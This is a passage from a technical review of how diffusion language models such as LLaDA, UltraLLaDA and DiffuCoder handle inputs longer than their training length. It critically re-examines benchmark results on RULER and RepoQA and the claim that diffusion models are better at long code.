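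With scaling at 16K, only the instruction-tuned version of LLaDA outperformed Llama 3 in question answering. It scored between 73.0% and 84.5%, compared with at most 63.0% for Llama 3. The base version scored between 41.0% and 54.0%, compared with 54.5% to 56.0% for the Llama 3 base model. Liu and colleagues nevertheless write that diffusion models are "consistently" better at these tasks. On LongBench, they found a consistent advantage for LLaDA only on synthetic tasks.

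### Extending the window by further training

He et al. extended LLaDA's context much further by training it for another 600 steps on books, using roughly 2.4 billion tokens in sequences of 64K. The resulting model, UltraLLaDA, found every needle in inputs of up to 128K tokens, and its perplexity stayed between 10.4 and 12.0.

On the harder tasks in RULER, UltraLLaDA did much better than the scaled model without further training, but its scores still fell:

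| Model | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, unmodified | 86.2% | 41.7% | Failed | Failed |
| LongLLaDA | 87.4% | 65.2% | 45.5% | 5.7% |
| UltraLLaDA | 88.4% | 86.2% | 77.5% | 73.6% |

UltraLLaDA's average RULER score at 32K combines very different results. The model scored 98.4% on variable tracking and 92.8% on needle retrieval, but only 29.3% on counting words and 29.0% on question answering, down from 68.5% at 4K. He and colleagues did not run RULER beyond 32K, so the evidence for the 128K window comes from needle retrieval and perplexity.

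This is context extension, although a 128K input is still twice as long as any sequence in the further training. Peng and colleagues' YaRN version of Llama 2, an autoregressive model, had already gone from 64K training sequences to 128K inputs.

He and colleagues also changed the scaling rule, doubling both the training length and the target length in the formula because LLaDA's relative positions run in both directions. This raises the critical dimension from 64 to 70. For a 128K target, it lowers λ from about 870 to about 560, so the rotations slow down less.

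One experiment compared two models that differed only in the scaling rule. The model whose rule counts both directions scored 70.8% on RULER at 32K, compared with 65.9% for the ordinary rule, and 83.0% compared with 79.5% at 16K. At 4K it scored slightly lower, 87.9% compared with 90.0%. The results favour the new rule on long inputs, but each rule was tested in only one training run. The experiment also varied the scaling factor, not the direction of attention, so a gentler slowdown might help a causal model as well.

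Developers often join several documents to fill a long training sequence. This creates an extra problem for models with bidirectional attention, because every token can attend to unrelated text on both sides. With documents simply joined, the extended model scored 63.0% on RULER at 32K. Adding a special token between documents raised this to 70.8%, and blocking attention between documents raised it to 73.6%. At 16K, however, the model scored higher with the special token (83.0%) than with blocking (77.5%).

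### Why nearby text still dominates

Piskorz, Pinneri and colleagues (2026) found in *Masks Can Be Distracting* that diffusion models do not use their whole input more evenly than autoregressive models, even within their training length, although they learn to restore tokens anywhere in the text. They gave LLaDA and Dream ten examples of a simple rule, such as choosing the adjective from three words, among 40 examples of a different task. The models then had to apply the rule to a new question.

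With the question at the end, the diffusion models' accuracy fell steadily as the ten useful examples moved further from it. Autoregressive models, by contrast, often do well when the useful text is at either end of the input. When Piskorz and colleagues moved the question, the diffusion models did best when the useful examples were close to it, wherever it was. This locality bias makes local perception on longer inputs less surprising, since the models already depend on nearby text within their training length.

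The training task may encourage the bias. The diffusion loss gives more weight to sequences with few masks, where the neighbouring words are usually enough to predict a masked token. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Accelerating the Training of Masked Diffusion Language Models*, measured how far other tokens influence what the model learns from one masked token. They compared the gradient (the direction in which training would change the weights) before and after masking eight more tokens.

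The two gradients had a similarity of only 0.108, where 1 means identical, when the eight hidden tokens were the nearest ones, within four places, and 0.935 when they came from anywhere within 128 places. This shows how weakly a diffusion model's training can reward attention to distant text. The training sequences were only 128 tokens long, so the experiment does not cover distances of thousands of tokens.

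The masks that stand in for the unwritten answer can also lower accuracy. Piskorz and colleagues added masks after a question with a one-token answer and scored only that answer. Accuracy fell by up to 23 percentage points for LLaDA's base version and 27 for its instruction-tuned version. Adding dots instead of masks lowered accuracy by only 3 and 10 points, so the masks did more harm than extra tokens alone. The drop in accuracy generally grew as they added more irrelevant examples.

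Dream was less sensitive to extra masks, losing 6 to 8 points with about 20 of them. Piskorz and colleagues suggest that masks are less central to how Dream works because it started from an autoregressive model. LLaDA recovered most of the lost accuracy when it filled in the masks over 40 steps instead of one. It also did so after a short round of further training that rewarded it for giving the same answer regardless of the number of masks.

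This may partly explain why LLaDA needed several sampling steps to retrieve anything past 8K. With one step, the model has to choose every token of its answer while all 32 masks are still present. Comparisons between diffusion models should therefore state the number of masks and steps, because either can change a score that seems to depend only on length.

Ge, Singh and colleagues (2025) describe another difference between diffusion and autoregressive models in a work-in-progress note on their software package, longdllm. They plotted the attention of one last-layer head in each of four models on a retrieval task at 32K. The two diffusion models, LLaDA and DiffuCoder, spread their attention more widely than the two autoregressive models and lacked a clear attention sink, the large weight that autoregressive models tend to place on the first tokens.

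Even so, both diffusion models placed considerable attention weight on the hidden passkey far beyond their training lengths, but their needle accuracy fell by more than half on inputs longer than 16K. Some of the information may therefore reach a model that still answers incorrectly, though a plot of one attention head cannot show where it gets lost. Wider attention would also make a model more vulnerable to dilution. LongRoPE2, an extension method that works well for autoregressive models, failed to give the diffusion models robust retrieval past 100K. Ge and colleagues had to modify it to reach 131K.

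### Larger models and continuous diffusion

In *LLaDA2.0*, Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025) describe much larger diffusion models, with 16 billion and 100 billion parameters. They converted autoregressive models to diffusion by training with increasingly large blocks, up to 4,096 tokens, and then with small ones again. The finished models generate text in blocks of 32 tokens, so they are only partly bidirectional.

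The native window is 32K. Within it, the larger model scored above 93% on RULER at every length, while the smaller one fell from 93.3% at 4K to 83.9% at 32K. Bie and colleagues then doubled the window to 64K with YaRN, and both models got worse. They did not report a test at 64K without YaRN, so these models provide no evidence for direct extrapolation. Their long window does show that the short range of LLaDA and Dream is not a general limit of diffusion models.

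The diffusion models described so far all restore masked tokens. Continuous diffusion language models instead start with a random vector at each position, gradually remove the noise, and turn the vectors into words at the end. In *RangeSWA*, Guo, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested three sizes of one such family, ELF, which has a training length of 1,024 tokens. The models wrote texts of up to 8K tokens, so the experiment tests writing long output, not reading long input.

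The table shows, for the middle-sized model, how predictable the generated text was to GPT-2, an older autoregressive model, and how many four-word sequences repeated.

| Method | Measure | 1K | 2K | 4K | 8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full bidirectional attention | Perplexity | 21.9 | 52.4 | 218.2 | 3.8 |
| Full bidirectional attention | Repetition | 3.7% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 95.1% |
| RangeSWA | Perplexity | 21.5 | 25.6 | 28.8 | 32.1 |
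| RangeSWA | Repetition | 3.6% | 1.8% | 1.4% | 1.2% |

With full attention, the text was already much less predictable at twice the training length. At 8K, the model repeated itself almost constantly, so its low perplexity there does not indicate a recovery. Position interpolation and NTK-aware scaling did not solve the problem. These models attend in both directions throughout, so bidirectional attention alone does not keep a diffusion model stable past its training length.

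Guo and colleagues propose RangeSWA, a method that needs no further training. Each token attends fully to a local window, to up to eight relevant blocks further away, and to summaries of the rest. The method keeps positions exact within 512 tokens and compresses greater distances into the trained range, much as Self-Extend does. It also adjusts attention to 12 control tokens, which carry information such as how much noise remains.

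In the smallest model at 8K, removing the adjustment to the control tokens' relative positions raised perplexity from 18.4 to 76.7. A plain sliding window had a perplexity of 153.6 at that length, though its text repeated less than RangeSWA's (2.8% compared with 6.2%). These models therefore fail partly for reasons specific to their design. Guo and colleagues have not yet tested RangeSWA extensively on large models.

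## Do diffusion models understand longer code better?

The claim that diffusion models handle longer code better rests mainly on one study, *Beyond Autoregression*. In it, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared diffusion and autoregressive (AR) models on writing code, and then on RepoQA, where a model has to find a function from its description and repeat it. In the November 2025 version, they concluded that diffusion models have "substantially better length extrapolation ability than AR LLMs", but in the September 2026 version, they call the same comparison "model-specific and not fully context-window matched".

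Three diffusion models failed less suddenly than one old autoregressive model, but the scores don't show that diffusion or bidirectional attention was the reason.

### The claim and its revision

For the first version, Li and colleagues tested four diffusion models on RepoQA. Three of them, LLaDA-1.5, DiffuCoder and Dream-Coder, have 7 or 8 billion parameters and a listed window of 4K tokens. The fourth, Mercury-Coder-Small, a commercial model from Inception Labs, has a listed window of 32K. They chose an autoregressive model to match each window, Llama-2-7B-chat for 4K and Qwen3-8B for 32K, and described this as a fair comparison.

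With 4K tokens of code, Llama 2 found fewer than 10% of the functions, while DiffuCoder found more than 30%. Between 8K and 64K tokens, Mercury's score fell by about 15% and Qwen3's by nearly 30%.

The second pair is weak evidence. On a log scale, most of the range from 8K to 64K falls within the 32K window, so the two declines mix ordinary deterioration with extrapolation. Mercury is also a closed model, which Li and colleagues could use only through the company's interface. The company has not disclosed the model's training length or any adjustment it makes for long inputs, so outsiders cannot tell whether the model was extrapolating.

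Qwen3's result counts against the general claim. It is an autoregressive model, and it still kept most of its score at twice its listed window, so not every autoregressive model behaves as Llama 2 did past 4K.

The 2026 version leaves out the comparison between Mercury and Qwen3. It says that the remaining test does not control for the context window, and it limits the conclusion to three diffusion models, one baseline and inputs of 1K to 8K tokens. It also warns that changes to Mercury's interface could prevent others from repeating the results. The abstract still makes a milder form of the original claim and omits most of the correction.

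### Scores from 1K to 8K tokens

The table gives the RepoQA scores from the 2026 version at the shortest and longest inputs. Retention is the 8K score divided by the 1K score.

| Model | Type | 1K | 8K | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | Autoregressive | 61.2% | 1.2% | 2% |
| LLaDA-1.5 | Diffusion | 57.2% | 14.8% | 26% |
| DiffuCoder | Diffusion | 37.2% | 28.5% | 77% |
| Dream-Coder | Diffusion | 44.0% | 8.3% | 19% |

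At 8K, all three diffusion models did better than Llama 2, which almost completely failed. But Llama 2, an autoregressive model, had the highest score of the four at every length up to 3K, which is comfortably within its training length. Llama 2 is a general chat model from 2023, while DiffuCoder and Dream-Coder are specialised code models from 2025.

Bidirectional models may have an advantage in RepoQA, where the description comes after the code. If the advantage were large, we would expect to see it at 1K as well. It may still exist, since the models differ in many other ways, but it was not enough to put any diffusion model ahead.

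The diffusion models did better than Llama 2, but they also differed widely from one another. DiffuCoder kept 77% of its score and Dream-Coder 19%, although both use bidirectional attention and have the same number of parameters. Something other than the direction of attention must explain most of that gap. DiffuCoder's retention looks better than it otherwise would because its score at 1K was the lowest, but its 28.5% at 8K is still the highest score at that length, nearly twice LLaDA-1.5's.

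LLaDA-1.5 lost 26.5 points between 1K and 4K and another 15.9 between 4K and 8K, so most of its decline came before the input was much longer than its training sequences.

RepoQA has 500 tasks, but a score of 28.5% would then mean 142.5 correct answers, which is impossible. Allowing for rounding, all the scores quoted here would fit 400 tasks. If 400 were used, the margin of error is about 4.5 points for a score near 30% and about 3.5 points for a score near 15%. Most of the gaps at 8K are larger than that.

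### Does LLaDA-1.5 use only the end of the input?

In the previous section's needle tests, LLaDA showed local perception, meaning that past its training length it found only what was in about the last 4K tokens. RepoQA spreads its functions evenly through the code, so we can check whether the same pattern would produce LLaDA-1.5's RepoQA scores.

Suppose that the model can use only the last 4K tokens of code, and that within them it does as well as it did on a 4K input, where it scored 30.7%. At 8K, half of the functions are in the last 4K, so it should score half of 30.7%. The table extends this to the other lengths. (The predictions are this report's own calculation, not Li and colleagues'.)

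| Code length | Share of functions in the last 4K | Predicted score | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5K | 80% | 24.6% | 27.5% |
| 6K | 67% | 20.5% | 20.5% |
| 7K | 57% | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| 8K | 50% | 15.4% | 14.8% |

The fit is very close from 6K on, and the difference at 5K is within the margin of error. On these numbers, LLaDA-1.5 did not benefit from the additional code. Keeping only the last 4K tokens would have given about the same scores.

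An exact match to one decimal place is partly luck, given margins of several points. The assumed even spread is also approximate, because the functions sit at just ten depths. At 6K, seven of the ten are in the last 4K, which would make the prediction 21.5% instead of 20.5%. At 7K, it would be 18.4%. Both predictions are still close to the actual scores.

The calculation can't establish how large the window is. If a model finds a share a of the functions in the last w tokens, and none before that, its score on N tokens of code is

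a · w / N

as long as N is larger than w. Doubling N halves the score, whatever a and w are. LLaDA-1.5's scores would fit a window of 4K in which it finds 31% of the functions. They would fit equally well with a window of about 2.1K in which it finds 57%, its score at 1K.

The curve also doesn't prove that there is a window. Longer code contains more functions, some of which resemble the right one. If LLaDA-1.5 chose more or less at random among the plausible candidates, and their number grew in proportion to the length of the code, its score would follow the same curve. Scores by depth would distinguish the two explanations, because a model confused by similar functions should get worse at every depth.

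### DiffuCoder and Dream-Coder started as autoregressive models

The window calculation does not match DiffuCoder's score. To score 28.5% at 8K using only the last 4K tokens, DiffuCoder would have to find 57% of the functions there, but it found only 37.2% in 1K of code. If it never does better than 37.2% on the part it can use, that part must be at least about 6K tokens long. DiffuCoder therefore seems to have found functions well beyond the 4K window that Li and colleagues list for it.

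This is the study's best evidence for long-range ability, but that ability may come from earlier autoregressive training rather than from diffusion. The model card for Apple's *DiffuCoder-7B-Base* lists Qwen2.5-7B, an autoregressive model, as its starting point. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) describes training at 4,096 tokens and then at 32,768, with the rotary base raised from 10,000 to 1,000,000. An input of 8K tokens is a quarter of that maximum length, so DiffuCoder was not extrapolating if its parent model's training counts.

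Dream-Coder has a similar history. *Dream-Coder 7B* (Xie, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes converting Qwen2.5-Coder, the code version of the same family, into a diffusion model. The conversion kept an offset from next-token prediction so that the model could keep using what it had already learned. *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* gives training lengths of 8,192 tokens for single files and then 32,768 for whole repositories, with the same change of base.

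Two of the three diffusion models inherited weights from models trained on sequences eight times as long as the diffusion models' listed windows. The third, LLaDA-1.5, comes from a family trained from scratch as diffusion models, and its scores are what we would expect if it ignored the extra code.

Inheritance can't be the whole explanation either, because Dream-Coder had the same advantage and lost most of its score. Converting a model to diffusion can evidently destroy its long-range ability, as it did in Dream, the general-purpose model from the previous section, which was trained for diffusion on sequences of 2,048 tokens. Dream-Coder scored 8.3% at 8K, below the 11.0% it would score if it could use only the last 2K tokens and did as well on them as it did at 1K.

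DiffuCoder may have kept more of its parent's range because its conversion was shorter. Apple reports two stages of 65 billion tokens each, while Xie and colleagues used 322 billion. This is a guess based on two models that also differ in their data and later training. Running Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-Coder on the same RepoQA inputs as the diffusion models converted from them would test it directly by showing what each conversion gained or lost. Dream-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder are a convenient pair because their base versions score about the same on short coding tasks, averaging 52.9% and 52.6% in Xie and colleagues' comparison.

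### Was Llama 2 a fair baseline?

Llama 2's sharp fall at 4K probably happened beyond its training length of 4,096 tokens, not within it. RepoQA counts only the code when it sets the length of an input. The rest of the prompt and the answer add more tokens, and the answer alone can be several hundred tokens long. Liu and colleagues point out in the RepoQA paper that a test with 16K tokens of code can need a window larger than 16K.

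With 4K tokens of code, Llama 2 would therefore have exceeded its training length while reading the description or writing the answer. The test counts tokens with the tokenizer of Code Llama, a descendant of Llama 2, so the count should be nearly exact for this model. The diffusion models use other tokenizers, which may have split the same code into fewer tokens. For Llama 2, the input labelled 4K is best treated as the first extrapolation test, and the one labelled 3K as the last test within its training length.

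Llama 2 was good up to its training length and useless soon after, as we'd expect of an unmodified rotary model from the earlier sections. The models also differ in rotary base, which is 10,000 for Llama 2, 500,000 for LLaDA and 1,000,000 for the two Qwen models. It's hard to say how much this matters, but a large base is not enough to prevent collapse, since Llama 3 collapsed with the same base as LLaDA.

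Two simple changes would probably have helped Llama 2 a great deal. The first is to delete the earlier code, keeping only the last 3K tokens of an 8K input. DiffuCoder scored above 30% at 4K in the first version of the study, so it presumably did at 3K too, where Llama 2 still scored higher. Llama 2 should therefore find at least 30% of the functions in the remaining three eighths of the code, for an overall score of 11% or more. That is not far below LLaDA-1.5's 14.8%, and well above the 1.2% that Llama 2 scored on the whole input.

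The second is to stretch the encoding. In the original RepoQA tests, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 53.6% with 16K tokens of code, twice its window. That score is the better of two results, one from dynamically scaling the rotary encoding and the other from overriding the length limit. It is almost twice DiffuCoder's score on half as much code, though Llama 3 is also a stronger model than Llama 2. For a developer searching long files, whether the encoding has been adjusted matters more than whether the model is autoregressive or diffusion-based.

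### Settings that autoregressive models don't have

A diffusion model's score also depends on how it generates the answer. Before generation begins, the user sets the number of masked positions, the number of steps and the remasking rule. Li and colleagues varied these settings on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems short enough that length is not an issue. The table shows how much the settings changed the score.

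| Model | Setting changed | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-1.5 | 512 steps to 64 steps | 42.1% | 9.1% |
| LLaDA-1.5 | Remasking by low confidence to random remasking | 48.2% | 15.2% |
| Dream-Coder | 128 masked positions to 64 | 64.0% | 40.9% |
| Dream-Coder | Temperature 0.2 to 0 | 75.0% | 59.8% |

These differences are as large as most of the gaps between models on RepoQA. (Temperature controls how random the output is. Autoregressive models have this setting too, but the two that Li and colleagues checked for this did better at 0 than at a high temperature.) RepoQA scores should depend on the same choices, because the model has to reproduce a whole function almost exactly. A long function will not fit if there are too few masked positions, and extra positions make the sequence longer from the first step.

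The best setting also varied by model. A setting that suits DiffuCoder may hurt Dream-Coder, so part of the large gap between them at 8K could come from how they generate output rather than how well they read the input. Running each model at several settings on the same short input would show how much.

Long code also makes diffusion slow. Without a cache of keys and values, the model processes the entire input again at every step. On HumanEval, where the prompts are short, DiffuCoder took 39.5 seconds per problem with 512 masked positions and 440 seconds with 2,048. Code Llama took 4.0 seconds with its cache and 8.3 without. An 8K prompt would add thousands of tokens to each step. This is a practical reason to generate in blocks or use fewer steps, though doing so reduces accuracy somewhat.

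### Completing a line and fixing a bug

The 2026 version adds RepoBench-C, where the model writes the next line of a file. The diffusion models' scores on it were nearly flat between 4K and 8K tokens, but LLaDA-1.5's RepoQA score halved over the same range. The flat scores alone are therefore weak evidence of good extrapolation.

The difference between the tasks is a likely explanation. The earlier results for CodeT5+ and Code Llama showed that nearby code is often enough to complete a line, so the RepoBench-C score of a model with local perception would barely fall as the prompt grows.

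*MHRC-Bench* (2026) supports the same conclusion for a less familiar kind of code. It tests the completion of code that describes computer hardware, with 512 to 8,192 tokens of context. Scores with 512 tokens were typically within a few points of those with 4,096, and sometimes higher. If eight times as much context makes so little difference, a flat curve doesn't show that a model is using the added context.

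RepoBench-C scores therefore don't show whether a diffusion model reads 8K tokens or 4K, unless the tester also runs each 8K prompt with only its last 4K tokens.

Li and colleagues also tried a much harder test, SWE-bench Verified, where a model has to fix real bugs from GitHub repositories. All six open diffusion models scored 0%. These scores cast doubt on the idea that diffusion models understand large code bases well, but they provide no evidence about extrapolation.

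Length may not have been the main obstacle. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming-contest problems that fit in a short prompt, five open diffusion models solved between 7.0% and 12.0% of the problems, each at its best temperature. Models that fail on most short problems would be unlikely to repair a large project, even if they handled long inputs well.

### Other comparisons on code

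Other researchers have reported larger advantages for diffusion models on code. *Exploring the Power of Diffusion Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025) compares models of about 7 billion parameters on 52,937 tasks, including writing code, detecting defects and repairing programs. The diffusion models were 30% more accurate on average, and 113% better at repairs that involve several files.

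The second figure, 113%, is a relative gain, so it could describe an improvement from 10% to 21.3%. It measures work across files, which doesn't require inputs longer than the training sequences, since two short files can easily fit in 4K tokens. The advantage would be evidence of extrapolation only if it grew as inputs got longer than the training sequences.

Diffusion models' overall advantage is not consistent across studies either. In the first version of Li and colleagues' paper, diffusion models averaged 66.7% on HumanEval and autoregressive models averaged 71.3%. On the newest LiveCodeBench problems, the averages were 14.9% and 18.9%, respectively. These averages depend heavily on the choice of models, and the diffusion group includes early general-purpose models as well as commercial ones.

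The underlying problem, according to *Stable-DiffCoder* (2026), is that earlier comparisons often changed the data, the architecture and the training procedure all at once. The paper tests what diffusion training adds when the data and the computing budget are fixed. Its model, also called Stable-DiffCoder, outperformed Seed-Coder, its autoregressive counterpart of the same size, on almost all of the paper's tests. This is much stronger evidence that diffusion training can improve a code model than any comparison with Llama 2.

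However, it is evidence about general coding ability, and a model can be better at code without being better at long code. In Li and colleagues' first version, Dream-Coder solved 76.2% of HumanEval and LLaDA-1.5 solved 43.3%, yet LLaDA-1.5 scored higher on RepoQA at both 1K and 8K. A pair like Stable-DiffCoder and Seed-Coder would be much better for testing extrapolation if both had the same training length and rotary base. He and colleagues describe the long-context behaviour of diffusion models as "largely uncharted". For code, the most informative comparison would be to run such a pair on identical RepoQA inputs, from well within the training length to several times beyond it, and report the scores by depth.
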